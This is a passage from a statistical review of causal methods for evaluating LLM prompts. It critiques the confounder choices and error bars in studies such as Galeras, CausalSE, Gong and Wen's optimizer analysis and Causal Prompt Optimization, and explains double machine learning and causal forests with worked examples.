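(1/2m) Σᵢ { 2TᵢYᵢ − 2(1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ } = mean score with the treatment − mean score with the control.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues chose prompt size, white space, number of tokens and lines of code as confounders because these correlate with the Levenshtein distance. Long functions are harder to reproduce character by character, but a function's length did not affect which prompt it was given.

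Matching gave different estimates from the other methods, with an effect for the second treatment twice as large. The likely reason is that when all the true propensities are equal, the estimated scores differ only by chance, so matching on them can pair a three-line function with a hundred-line one.

So the estimates are credible as differences between these prompts on this measure, though the propensity scores add nothing to them. It is less clear what we can conclude from them about prompting. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues attribute the second treatment's advantage over the first "purely" to the information in the prompt. But besides including the docstring, the second treatment came in two messages and asked for comments to be removed, which could raise similarity by itself. The ranking also depends on the measure. By BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with the reference,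 the second treatment did worst, with 0.42 against 0.444 for the control and 0.45 for the first treatment.

### The null result in CausalSE

In *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on Galeras, introduce CausalSE, a procedure for causal analysis in software engineering. They demonstrate it on functions from Galeras, running three similar prompts on GPT-3 and averaging five completions of each. They conclude that longer prompts seem to help in a plain comparison but have no statistically significant effect after adjustment for confounders such as code length and complexity.

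Their results don't support this. The outcome is now a normalized distance, so a positive effect means worse code. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference from control | +0.0090 | −0.0083 |
| Stratification | +0.0090 (p = 0.001) | −0.0083 (p = 0.001) |
| Weighting | +0.0090 (p = 0.001) | −0.0083 (p = 0.001) |
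| Matching | +0.0042 (p = 0.42) | −0.0098 (p = 0.29) |

Stratification and weighting give the same differences as the raw comparison to four decimal places, and both differences are significant. With matching, neither is significant. The matched estimate of the second treatment's benefit is larger than the raw one but much noisier, which is why it isn't significant. If confounding had produced the apparent benefit, adjusting for it should have shrunk the estimate.

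These data are also crossed, with about 2,900 functions each given three prompts to make up the 8,770 data points that Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues report. The properties of the functions therefore can't have confounded the comparison, and the natural way to match is to pair each function with itself across prompts. Even without pairing, both raw differences are about seven times their standard error, judging by the bootstrapped errors of each mean.

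The two studies' results therefore agree much more than their conclusions do. In both, the first treatment did worse than the control and the second did better, and stratification and weighting gave the same estimates as the raw differences. Galeras took its headline figures from those two methods, while the CausalSE conclusion relies on matching. The 2026 paper is inconsistent on this point. It prefers stratification and weighting when discussing the estimates, because they held up better under refutation tests, and it later calls the second treatment's improvement marginal but statistically significant.

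Cosine similarity to the original code makes a null result even harder to believe. It was 0.526 for the control, 0.434 for the first treatment and 0.577 for the second, with standard errors below 0.005. These are the clearest differences in the study, although Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues describe them as unclear. The second treatment again included the docstring, so the results are evidence that a description of the function helps, not that longer wording does.

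### Covariates that the prompt itself changes

Both studies also treat some consequences of the prompt as if they were background characteristics. The text of the Galeras paper lists prompt size among the variables controlled for, but a note under one table says it was left out because it depends on the treatment. The adjusted and raw differences match closely, which suggests that prompt size had little or no role in the calculation. Properly adjusting for it would have distorted the estimated effect.

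The CausalSE data show how. Prompts under the first treatment average 52.9 words, compared with 38.9 under the control. The shortest prompt goes from 7 words to 21 and the longest from 622 to 636, and the standard deviation doesn't change at all. The first treatment seems to be the control prompt plus 14 words. (This is odd in itself, because the paper describes a treatment that includes only the function's signature and leaves out the partial code. The lengths suggest that the code was still there.)

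Let s be the number of words of code in the prompt and leave out the words the two prompts share. The prompt length is then L = s + 14T. Suppose that similarity falls by b points for every extra word of code, that prompt length has no effect of its own, and that the true effect of the treatment is τ. An analyst who compares prompts of equal length compares treated functions with control functions that are 14 words longer, and so harder. The result is

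τ + 14b

instead of τ. If b is 0.2, a useless prompt appears to add 2.8 points. Adjusting for the length of the code as well doesn't help, because L − s reveals which prompt was used. Every propensity is then 0 or 1, and overlap fails completely.

If prompt length does have an effect of its own, adjusting for it removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure, which is a more familiar problem. In either case, the safe covariates are the function's own characteristics, because they were fixed before anyone wrote a prompt.

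Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues leave prompt length out of their main model but use it as an instrumental variable in two others. Prompt length isn't a valid instrument because it results from the choice of prompt instead of influencing it, and because long prompts contain long functions, which are harder to complete. The two models estimate an effect of +0.14 for both treatments, which would raise the mean distance from 0.048 under the control to about 0.19. The observed means under the treatments are 0.057 and 0.040. The paper calls these models inconclusive, but their estimate can't be right, because every function received every prompt and the observed means therefore estimate the potential outcomes directly.

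One of them also includes the length of the generated code as an effect modifier, a variable that changes how large the effect is. The model wrote an average of 85 words under the control, 113 under the first treatment and 60 under the second. Because extra text increases the distance from the reference, output length is a mediator, and comparing outputs of the same length would hide much of the first treatment's harm.

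### Edits chosen by prompt optimizers

Propensity scores are much better suited to prompt optimizers, which choose their edits based on earlier results. Gong and Wen's *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* analysed 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy, a framework for building and optimizing prompts, and used another 17,708 pairs from the optimizers TextGrad and GEPA as a secondary check. The outcome is the new prompt's accuracy minus the old prompt's.

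The treatment, as before, is a revision that raises GPT-4o's score for a feature. The propensity model predicts this from the state of things before the edit:

- the old prompt's length and number of worked examples
- its headroom, meaning one minus a base accuracy
- the framework, model and dataset
- the optimization step

All of these precede the edit, so the analysis avoids the mistake of adjusting for its consequences.

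Gong and Wen use stabilized weights, which put the overall share of treated or untreated revisions on top of the fraction:

w = P(T = 1)/e(X) if T = 1, and w = P(T = 0)/(1 − e(X)) if T = 0.

In the log of easy and hard questions, half of the questions were treated, so these weights would be 2.5 and 0.625 instead of 5 and 1.25. The weighted averages don't change, because each is divided by the sum of its weights. Gong and Wen cap the weights at 10, then subtract the weighted mean gain of the untreated revisions from that of the treated ones. The adjustment changed the estimates by 1.8 points on average.

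Gong and Wen ran 60 tests, each for one feature in one group of tasks. Chance alone would have produced about three results with p < 0.05, and they found 11. Two of those remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. In a separate analysis, they searched the inserted text for set phrases and ran 15 more tests, two of which also remained significant after correction.

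| Revision | Tasks | Adjusted difference in gain | Results by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised extraneous load (redundant content) | Sequential | −6.0 points | Last Letters only |
| Raised metacognition (prompts to reason or self-monitor) | Sequential | +6.2 | Last Letters only |
| Inserted a meta-instruction ("make sure to", "do not") | Mathematics | −10.3 | MultiArith −27.7, GSM8K −1.9 (both unadjusted) |
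| Inserted a clarity constraint ("concisely", "avoid") | Logical | −8.3 | Boolean Expressions −9.9, Coin Flip −7.1 |

According to the paper's conclusion, all four findings involve at least two datasets, but in its appendix both sequential results come from Last Letters, a task that involves joining the final letters of words. The mathematics result depends largely on 64 revisions for MultiArith, since only 14 revisions for GSM8K inserted a meta-instruction. The result for clarity constraints looks the most consistent of the four because its size is similar on both datasets.

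Gong and Wen also report that the finding on extraneous load is stable when they leave out one dataset at a time. The splits they list compare commonsense tasks with mathematics and don't test the sequential estimate, which can't be tested this way because there is only one sequential dataset.

### Why Gong and Wen decline to call the effects causal

Gong and Wen describe their estimates as adjusted associations, which seems right because the weights can't fully remove the confounding by past performance described earlier. Models also differ in how they follow instructions, and the covariates only partly capture these differences. In addition, most revisions change several things at once. Gong and Wen still suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that optimizers might use fewer meta-instructions on arithmetic.

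In the observational data, inserting step-by-step language was associated with a 4.8-point smaller gain on mathematics, though the difference didn't survive correction. In a small experiment by the same researchers, adding a structured step-by-step instruction directly raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, from 28% to 60% on 25 GSM8K questions. Both results may be correct, because the optimizers were adding vague phrases to prompts for models that already scored about 97%. But the observational figure would have been badly misleading as general advice about step-by-step prompting.

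Extraneous load and its supposed proxy, word count, have opposite signs on sequential tasks for a fairly simple reason. When Gong and Wen checked GPT-4o's feature scores against simple text counts, word count correlated with intrinsic load, the complexity of the task itself (0.566), rather than extraneous load. Word count is therefore a poor check on redundancy, and the text counts provide no independent support for the finding on extraneous load.

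The metacognition score is better supported. It has a correlation of 0.691 with the density of metacognitive words, and the estimates for metacognition and for reasoning words agree in sign in each of the five task groups. On sequential tasks they are almost equal, at +6.2 and +6.4 points. Reasoning words were also associated with higher gains on sequential tasks in the TextGrad and GEPA data, though Gong and Wen did not repeat the full weighting procedure there. These checks do not remove confounding, since both measures describe the same revisions, but they make it less likely that the result is an artifact of GPT-4o's scoring.

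### Noise in the earlier prompt's score

An optimizer can also make edits look effective when they do nothing. A prompt's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus an error, which comes from luck with the chosen questions and from randomness in the model's answers. If the true accuracies of the old and new prompts are a₁ and a₂ and the errors are ε₁ and ε₂, then

measured gain = (a₂ − a₁) + ε₂ − ε₁.

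*How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* gives the same algebra for people tested before and after brain stimulation. Using the same questions for both prompts cancels the error that the two scores share. The rest of ε₁ is subtracted in full, so a first score that is low by chance produces an apparent gain.

Suppose that every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, that each measurement gives 75% or 85% with equal probability, and that no edit has any effect. Prompts that scored 75% will gain 5 points on average at the next measurement, and prompts that scored 85% will lose 5. Suppose also that an optimizer adds "make sure to" when it revises 80% of the low-scoring prompts and 20% of the high-scoring ones. Revisions with the phrase will gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points on average and the others will lose 3, so the phrase will appear to add 6 points even though it has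 no effect.

Adjusting for the old prompt's measured score solves this, because prompts that scored 75% gain 5 points with or without the phrase. But the same adjustment can create a bias if the optimizer's choice depends on the prompts' true accuracy. Suppose the phrase goes to prompts with a true accuracy of 70%, other edits go to prompts with 90%, and no edit has any effect. Each measurement is 10 points too high or too low. Without adjustment, both groups correctly show an average change of zero. The only measured score the groups share is 80%, which is 10 points too high for the weak prompts and 10 points too low for the strong ones. When prompts with that score are measured again, the weak ones fall by 10 points on average and the strong ones rise by 10, so the phrase appears to lower accuracy by 20 points. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*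 describes the same problem in health research, where matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

This affects how to read Gong and Wen's largest finding, that meta-instructions go with losses in mathematics. They suggest this may be because optimizers insert the instructions when a prompt is scoring poorly. If the poor scores were just bad luck, the next score would tend to rise and the instructions would look helpful. The explanation works better if those prompts were lastingly weak and the adjustment compared them with stronger prompts that had scored equally badly by chance. Whether the adjustment made that comparison depends on what headroom measures. If headroom is based on the old prompt's own score, noise alone should make headroom and gain rise together, but their correlation was only 0.047. If it is based on a fixed starting accuracy for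 each dataset, the weights don't adjust for luck in the old prompt's score.

The errors can be large in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran GEPA and MIPROv2 (the optimizer behind Gong and Wen's DSPy data) and measured the real gains on 600 questions kept out of the search. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, they showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. MIPROv2 with 16 questions returned prompts for the banking task that were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although its validation scores implied a gain of 5 points.

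Selection is part of the cause, because an optimizer keeps the prompts that scored best, and these tend to have scored well partly by chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, 25 from optimizers and 11 with a one-line change. They measured each prompt's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst. The best of the 36 beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, but noise alone would give the best of 36 equally good prompts an average lead of 2.7 points.

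Selection also biases the estimated effects of later edits. Hu and Tang point out that once an optimizer keeps a prompt that scored well partly by luck, every later revision is compared with that inflated score. Early edits then look better than they are and later ones may look worse, so any feature that optimizers tend to add late in a run can seem harmful. Gong and Wen include the optimization step among the covariates, which should help, but only if scores become inflated at a similar rate in different runs.

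A more reliable remedy is to score the old and new prompts on questions that the optimizer never used. The optimizer's choice of edit then can't depend on the errors in those scores, so the noise no longer biases comparisons between kinds of edit. Hu and Tang tried this on whole runs that selected prompts using 16 questions. Scoring the first and current prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as most of the effects in Gong and Wen's tables, and Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

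## Estimating question-specific effects with double machine learning

Outcome regression needs a good model of the score, and propensity methods need a good model of how users or software chose the wording. Double machine learning fits both models and combines them so that moderate errors in each have little effect on the estimate. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues developed it in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). In 2026, Chen and colleagues used it in Causal Prompt Optimization (CPO) to estimate which wording suits each question.

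### Predicting, subtracting and regressing

The usual starting point is a partially linear model:

Y = θT + g(X) + U,

T = m(X) + V.

Here θ is the effect of the wording, g(X) is the part of the score that depends on the question, and m(X) is the part of the choice of wording that depends on the question. If the wording is either used or not, m(X) is the propensity score. U and V are noise. The model is linear in the wording, but g and m can take any shape. Estimation has four steps.

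1. Predict the score from the question alone, ignoring the wording. Call the prediction ℓ̂(X).
2. Predict the wording from the question. Call the prediction m̂(X).
3. Subtract both predictions, which leaves Ỹ = Y − ℓ̂(X) and T̃ = T − m̂(X).
4. Regress one remainder on the other: θ̂ = Σ T̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ T̃ᵢ².

In the log where users add an instruction mostly to hard questions, the average score is 0.91 on easy questions and 0.58 on hard ones. The share asked with the instruction is 0.2 for easy questions and 0.8 for hard ones.

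| | Questions | Average score minus prediction | Wording minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the instruction | 100 | 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Easy, without it | 400 | 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Hard, with the instruction | 400 | 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Hard, without it | 100 | 0.50 − 0.58 = −0.08 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

Multiplying the two remainders and summing over all the questions gives 3.2 + 0.8 + 1.6 + 6.4 = 12. The squared wording remainders add up to 160, so the estimate is 12/160 = 0.075, or +7.5 points, which equals the true average effect.

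The match is partly luck, because the regression gives more weight to kinds of question where the wording varies more. The weight is proportional to m(X)(1 − m(X)), which is 0.16 for both kinds in this log. If users had added the instruction to half of the easy questions and nine-tenths of the hard ones, the estimate would be (0.25 × 5 + 0.09 × 10)/0.34 = 6.3 points. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives another formula for analysts who need the ATE itself. It averages the differences predicted by an outcome regression, then corrects that average using the regression's errors, weighted by inverse propensity.

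### Why moderate errors do little damage

Machine learning methods often pull their predictions towards the average to make them less sensitive to noise. Suppose the model of the scores does this in the log, so its predictions are 5 points too low for easy questions and 5 points too high for hard ones.

A simpler method would predict each question's score without the instruction, subtract that prediction from the recorded score, and regress the remainder on T itself. With correct predictions (90% and 50%), this gives 9 points, the average effect among the questions that received the instruction. With the 5-point errors, it gives 6 points. If the prediction errors were half as large, the estimate would be off by 1.5 points instead of 3.

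In double machine learning, the same errors in the predicted score don't change the estimate if the model of the wording is right. Among easy questions, the wording remainders are 0.8 for 100 questions and −0.2 for 400, which add up to zero, so a constant error in the predicted score cancels out. If only the model of the wording is wrong, the estimate is slightly off when that model's errors are small. With predicted shares of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, and correct predictions of the score, the estimate is 7.4 points. If both models are wrong, it falls to 5.8 points, an error of 1.7. Halving both sets of errors brings it to 7.1 points, an error of 0.4.

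Chernozhukov and colleagues show that small model errors generally cause little bias, because the bias depends on products of errors. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. With 10,000 independent records, errors of about 0.1 in each model multiply to about 0.01, which is roughly the size of the sampling error.

Ahrens and colleagues warn that standard machine learning tools with default settings may not be accurate enough for this, and that reasonable choices of tool can lead to different conclusions. The method also doesn't correct for confounders missing from X. If the log didn't record difficulty, neither model could account for it, and the product of their errors would be large.

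### Cross-fitting

The first two steps can also fail by fitting the data too closely. A model that fit every score exactly would leave nothing after the subtraction, so the estimated effect would be zero whatever the true effect was.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the questions into, say, five groups, fits both models on four of them, and predicts the scores and wordings in the fifth. After repeating this for each group, the analyst runs the final regression on all the remainders together. Chernozhukov and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with a deliberately flawed model whose predictions include a tiny share of each record's own noise. The model was very accurate, but the final estimate was clearly biased until they split the data.

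All records of the same question should go into the same group. Ahrens and colleagues describe the same rule for data with repeated observations of one unit.

### Causal forests

So far θ has been a single number. CPO uses a causal forest to let it vary between questions. Wager and Athey (2015) introduced causal forests in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, and Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) generalised the method in *Generalized Random Forests*.

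A causal forest is a large collection of decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Each tree splits its data where the estimated effects on the two sides differ most, whereas an ordinary tree separates high scores from low ones. Using the same data to choose the splits and estimate the effects would tend to exaggerate these differences, so each tree uses one part of its data for the splits and another for the estimates, a precaution called honesty. The trees also use the remainders from step 3, because otherwise confounding can distort the early splits (*Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning*, 2024).

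For a new question x, the forest gives each past record i a weight αᵢ(x), which is larger the more often the two land in the same final group. It then runs the regression from step 4 with those weights:

θ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) T̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ αᵢ(x) T̃ᵢ².

In the log, trees that split by difficulty would give effects of 4/80 = 0.05 for easy questions and 8/80 = 0.10 for hard ones, which are the true values.

Wager and Athey prove that the estimates approach the true effects as the data grow, provided there is no unmeasured confounding. A causal forest needs that assumption because, as *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of euro adoption, notes, the method "does not create exogenous variation where none exists".

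### How Causal Prompt Optimization works

CPO first estimates the effects of prompts from past answers, then uses those estimates to search for a good prompt for each new question. For the first stage, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, answer every question with every prompt. This produced 37,185 answers on MATH (competition mathematics problems), 20,502 on VisEval (writing code that draws charts), and 26,240 on DABench (data analysis).

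With up to 201 prompts per task, the treatment is a vector of coordinates, z, instead of 0 or 1. An embedding model turns each prompt into 768 numbers, and principal component analysis compresses them. This technique finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A prompt's positions along the first few directions make up z. For MATH, Chen and colleagues kept 15 components for the prompts and used the same procedure to get 40 for the questions.

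They then follow the four steps. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, predicts the score and the prompt's coordinates from the question. A causal forest estimates θ(x), which now has one coefficient for each prompt component. The predicted effect of prompt t on question x, compared with the control prompt t₀, is

τ̂(x, t) = θ̂(x) · (z − z₀).

That is, the difference between the two prompts on each component, multiplied by its coefficient and added up.

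For each new question, a language model writes five variants of the control prompt. CPO scores them with this formula, keeps the best three, and has the model write five variants of each. It then repeats these steps once with the new variants, which gives 5 + 15 + 15 = 35 candidates from seven calls to the model that writes prompts. The model that answers the question doesn't need to run until CPO has chosen a prompt.

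CPO's search takes little compute, but collecting the data for it took 26,240 model calls. That is more than twice the 5,000 to 10,000 calls that Chen and colleagues estimate rival optimizers need to find one prompt for DABench. They argue that CPO becomes cheaper over time because a company can retrain it on its accumulated logs without new calls. But users or software will have chosen the prompts in those logs, so results from a crossed grid are weak evidence of how CPO would perform when trained on them.

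### Ranking and accuracy

| | MATH | VisEval | DABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking agreement, predictive baseline | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.135 |
| Ranking agreement, CPO | 0.061 | 0.128 | 0.151 |
| Accuracy, control prompt | 88.33% | 50.25% | 54.00% |
| Accuracy, best rival | 89.33% | 53.25% | 62.33% |
| Accuracy, CPO | 90.00% | 54.75% | 65.33% |

The predictive baseline uses similar machine learning to predict the score directly from the question and the prompt. Ranking agreement is Kendall's tau-b, measured on held-out data. For each question, this is the number of prompt pairs that the model orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, scaled to allow for ties. Chen and colleagues average this over questions. A value of 0 is no better than chance.

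All of these values are low. If half of the prompts lead to a correct answer on a question, a tau-b of 0.061 means that CPO ranks a successful prompt above a failed one about 54% of the time, compared with 53% for the baseline's 0.044. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. Even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.71 on such a question because so many prompts are tied, and with one sampled answer per prompt, some successes are due to chance.

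CPO had the highest overall accuracy on all three tasks, though its lead was only two questions in 300 on MATH and about three in 90 on DABench. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to hard questions. The DABench results support this, since CPO scored 50% on the hard questions, against 42% for the next best method. But CPO had no lead on the hardest questions in the other two tasks. It tied with APE, another automatic optimizer, at 82% on MATH, and scored 34% on VisEval, against 36% for APE.

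Some of the competing methods produced poor prompts. TextGrad's optimized prompt for VisEval is identical to the control prompt, and PromptBreeder's contains a stray passage about a friend's bar chart.

### No question confounding in a crossed grid

Chen and colleagues argue that CPO has an advantage because it separates the quality of a prompt from the difficulty of the questions, which the predictive baseline confounds. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they kept CPO's search and replaced only its scores with the baseline's predictions. Accuracy on the hardest MATH questions fell from 82% to 80%.

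If the drop isn't chance, the scores must be responsible, since nothing else changed. But confounding by the question can't be the reason, because in a crossed grid a prompt's coordinates don't depend on the question:

E[z | x] = z̄ for every x,

where z̄ is the average over the 201 prompts. Step 2 has nothing to predict, and step 3 subtracts the same constant from every prompt. Now write Yᵢⱼ for the score of question i with prompt j. For each component, the top line of the regression in step 4 becomes

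Σᵢ Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)(Yᵢⱼ − ℓ̂(xᵢ)) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)Yᵢⱼ.

The term ℓ̂(xᵢ) drops out because it is the same for every prompt and the differences zⱼ − z̄ add up to zero, so it doesn't matter how well step 1 predicted the question's difficulty. On a complete grid, double machine learning therefore gives the same average effects as an ordinary regression of the score on the wording. The same is true within any group of questions that a causal forest forms, as long as the group includes all the prompts for each question. In practice each tree uses only a random part of the grid, so subtracting the predicted difficulty can still reduce noise, but there is no systematic bias for it to remove.

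The advantage over the baseline must then come from the structure of the model or from lower variance, and structure seems likelier. The baseline has to fit all the variation in scores, much of which probably comes from the questions. A limited number of small trees will mostly split on the question and may hardly use the prompt, like the single-split tree that estimated an effect of exactly zero. By contrast, CPO's last step models only what remains after subtracting difficulty, and gives every prompt component a coefficient.

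The results with less data support the same conclusion. On MATH, CPO ranked prompts worse than the baseline when trained on about 22,000 or 26,000 answers, and better from about 29,000. There was no confounding at any of these sizes, so this pattern can't be explained by Chen and colleagues' claim that a causal method needs a certain amount of data to disentangle confounding. A method with lower variance would normally have its largest advantage when data are scarce, but CPO beat the baseline only with more data.

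DABench may be a partial exception. During the search on that task, Chen and colleagues put the question's text back into each candidate prompt before embedding the prompt, so the coordinates depend on the question even though the assignment of prompts doesn't. If they embedded the training prompts the same way, step 2 had that dependence to remove. Embedding the prompts without the question would have avoided the problem.

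A fairer baseline would predict how far each score is above or below that question's average over all prompts. If this baseline matched CPO, CPO's advantage would have come from the choice of what to predict. To test the claim about confounding, the researchers could delete answers from the grid until mostly elaborate prompts remained for hard questions and mostly simple prompts for easy ones, as might happen in a real log. If the claim is right, CPO's lead over the predictive baseline should then grow.

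### Whether the effects really differ between questions

Writing a separate prompt for each question is worthwhile only if the best wording differs between questions in a predictable way. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured part of this in *Brittlebench*. They altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example with typos, extra spaces or paraphrases, and split the variance in correctness into two parts:

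Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The second part was about half of the total for most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Whether a model gets a question right therefore often depends on how the question is presented. But they ran each version only once, so they treat these shares as upper bounds that may include random variation between runs. CPO can use a real difference only if the question's embedding helps to predict it.

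CPO has little data for learning such patterns. The MATH grid has 37,185 answers but only 185 questions, from which the forest must learn how 15 coefficients vary over 40 question components.

Neither ranking agreement nor final accuracy shows that CPO learned question-specific effects. A single ranking of prompts, used for every question, could also score above zero on tau-b. The obvious baseline uses the prompt with the highest average accuracy in the grid for every question. It requires no further calls, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. Without it, it's hard to tell how much of CPO's gain comes from adapting to the question and how much from finding prompts that are better in general.

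### Are principal components meaningful treatments?

The largest correlation that Chen and colleagues single out between a component and one of their seven design patterns is 0.179, on VisEval, which is about what chance would produce. With 201 unrelated prompts, a correlation between two independent quantities has a standard error of about 0.07. They kept ten components for VisEval, which gives 70 correlations with the seven patterns, and the largest of 70 chance values would typically be about 0.18. The prompts are also related because they reuse 30 instructions and 64 sets of examples, which makes large chance correlations more likely.

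The components describe real differences between the texts, but those differences may have little to do with how the instruction is worded. Worked examples often take up most of a prompt, so a leading component could reflect whether the examples are about geometry or algebra. Two prompts can also have similar coordinates but very different effects, as "always show your working" and "never show your working" might. In that case, the same coordinate covers several versions of the treatment, which violates the consistency assumption.

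CPO can still find good prompts this way, but its coefficients can't tell a writer what to change.

Accuracy also depends on the number of components. Chen and colleagues tried six settings on VisEval, and overall accuracy ranged from 46.75% to 54.75%. Their main results use the highest figure, and the two lowest are below the control prompt's 50.25%. They blame the poor results with many components on a lack of overlap, which seems unlikely because every question received every prompt. With only 102 questions, a simpler explanation is that the extra components gave the model more noise to fit.

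### Can a linear effect be trusted for new prompts?

CPO's formula assumes that moving twice as far along a component has twice the effect. Suppose a component measures how much detail a prompt gives, and prompts at −1, 0 and +1 have accuracies of 70%, 80% and 74%. The best-fitting straight line rises by 2 points per unit. It ranks +1 above 0, although 0 is best, and would rank a new prompt at +2 above both. A search for the highest predicted effect will therefore tend to favour prompts at or beyond the edge of the data, where the prediction is least reliable. The formula also doesn't limit the predicted effect, so it can predict a 10-point gain on a question the model already answers correctly 95% of the time with the control prompt.

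Other studies suggest that accuracy doesn't change so smoothly. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the accuracies of two prompts become unrelated as the distance between their embeddings grows. On two of three tasks, writing financial formulas and operating everyday apps, this happened within a small distance. On the third, labelling financial terms, accuracy stayed correlated over about four times that distance. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) plots accuracy against the first two principal components of a set of prompts. Neighbouring prompts mostly performed alike, but near the boundary between good and bad regions, slight changes in wording could change accuracy a lot. A linear formula can't represent such sudden changes, and even on a smooth task it assumes far more than that neighbouring prompts perform alike.

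The held-out rankings are only a mild test of this assumption, because the held-out prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. The search explicitly asks the model to write better prompts, and these may differ more from the training prompts. When Chen and colleagues picked at random from these candidates, the result was often worse than the control prompt. They cite 44% against 57% on hard DABench questions, though their main table gives 57% as the control's score on medium questions. CPO's choices did better than random ones at every difficulty level, so its scores seem to contain some information about prompts outside the grid.

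The predicted gain of the winning prompt is still likely to be too high, because the best of 35 noisy predictions is usually an overestimate. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they repeatedly tested new prompts on users of a mental-health chatbot and kept the winners. The measured gains in next-day user retention added up to 29.4%, but only 13.2% remained after correcting for selection. A company using CPO could check the predicted gain by running the task model with a few of the top-scoring prompts on questions with known answers. This would cost far less than building the grid and wouldn't require assuming that the effect is linear.

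## Error bars and checks on the estimate

On the 300 MATH test questions, CPO got 270 right and its closest rival, APE, got 268. CPO might not stay ahead if Chen and colleagues repeated the test, because they might draw different questions, or the model, which samples its words, might answer the same questions differently. A repeated study of a wording feature such as clarity might also use different instructions to represent that feature. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between such repetitions, so its size depends on which of the questions, answers and instructions the analyst allows to vary.

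Whether to include the error from sampling questions depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. Someone who cares only about those 300 questions can ignore this error. Most claims about prompts concern generalized accuracy, because people usually want to use a prompt on questions whose answers they don't already have.

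### Paired differences

Let dᵢ be question i's score with the treatment minus its score with the control. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from these differences:

SE = √(Var(d) / n).

With right-or-wrong scoring, let b be the share of questions the model gets right only with the treatment, and c the share it gets right only with the control. Then

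Var(d) = b + c − (b − c)².

Questions that are easy or hard under both wordings add nothing to b or c, so pairing removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. Readers who have only the two accuracies, p₁ and p₀, must use the unpaired formula, which usually gives a larger figure:

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n).

| Comparison | Questions | Difference (points) | Unpaired standard error |
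|---|---|---|---|
| SCIE and its starting instruction, GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,319 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| CPO and best rival, MATH | 300 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| CPO and best rival, VisEval | 400 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CPO and best rival, DABench | 90 | 3.0 | 7.2 at most |
| CPO with causal and with predictive scores, hardest MATH questions | 100 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Galeras, second treatment and control | 2,926 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

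(The DABench figure is an upper limit because partial credit reduces the variance. The Galeras figure uses the spread of its similarity scores.)

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the Galeras result passes.

Pairing could change whether SCIE's gain is statistically significant. If the two instructions led to different scores on 10% of the questions, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the gain would just reach significance. At 20%, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the gain would not be significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, a different Wang from SCIE's lead author) gives a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error is usually close to that of one model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.2 points here. One model's scores under two wordings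 may match on more questions than two models' scores do, so the true standard error could be lower.

A paired test would not make CPO's lead on MATH statistically significant. In the most favourable case, the two methods differed on only two questions and CPO got both right. Two coin tosses land on the same side half the time, so the p-value would still be 0.5. Chen and colleagues' main evidence for the causal method, the comparison of causal with predictive scores, also depends on two questions.

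Comparing a method with the best of nine rivals is a strict test, because luck is likely to have raised the best rival's score a little. CPO's gains over the control prompt were 1.7, 4.5 and 11.3 points on the three tasks. No single gain is significant in an unpaired test, but together they are about 2.0 standard errors from zero, which is borderline. The VisEval gain also comes from the best of six settings, which biases it upward.

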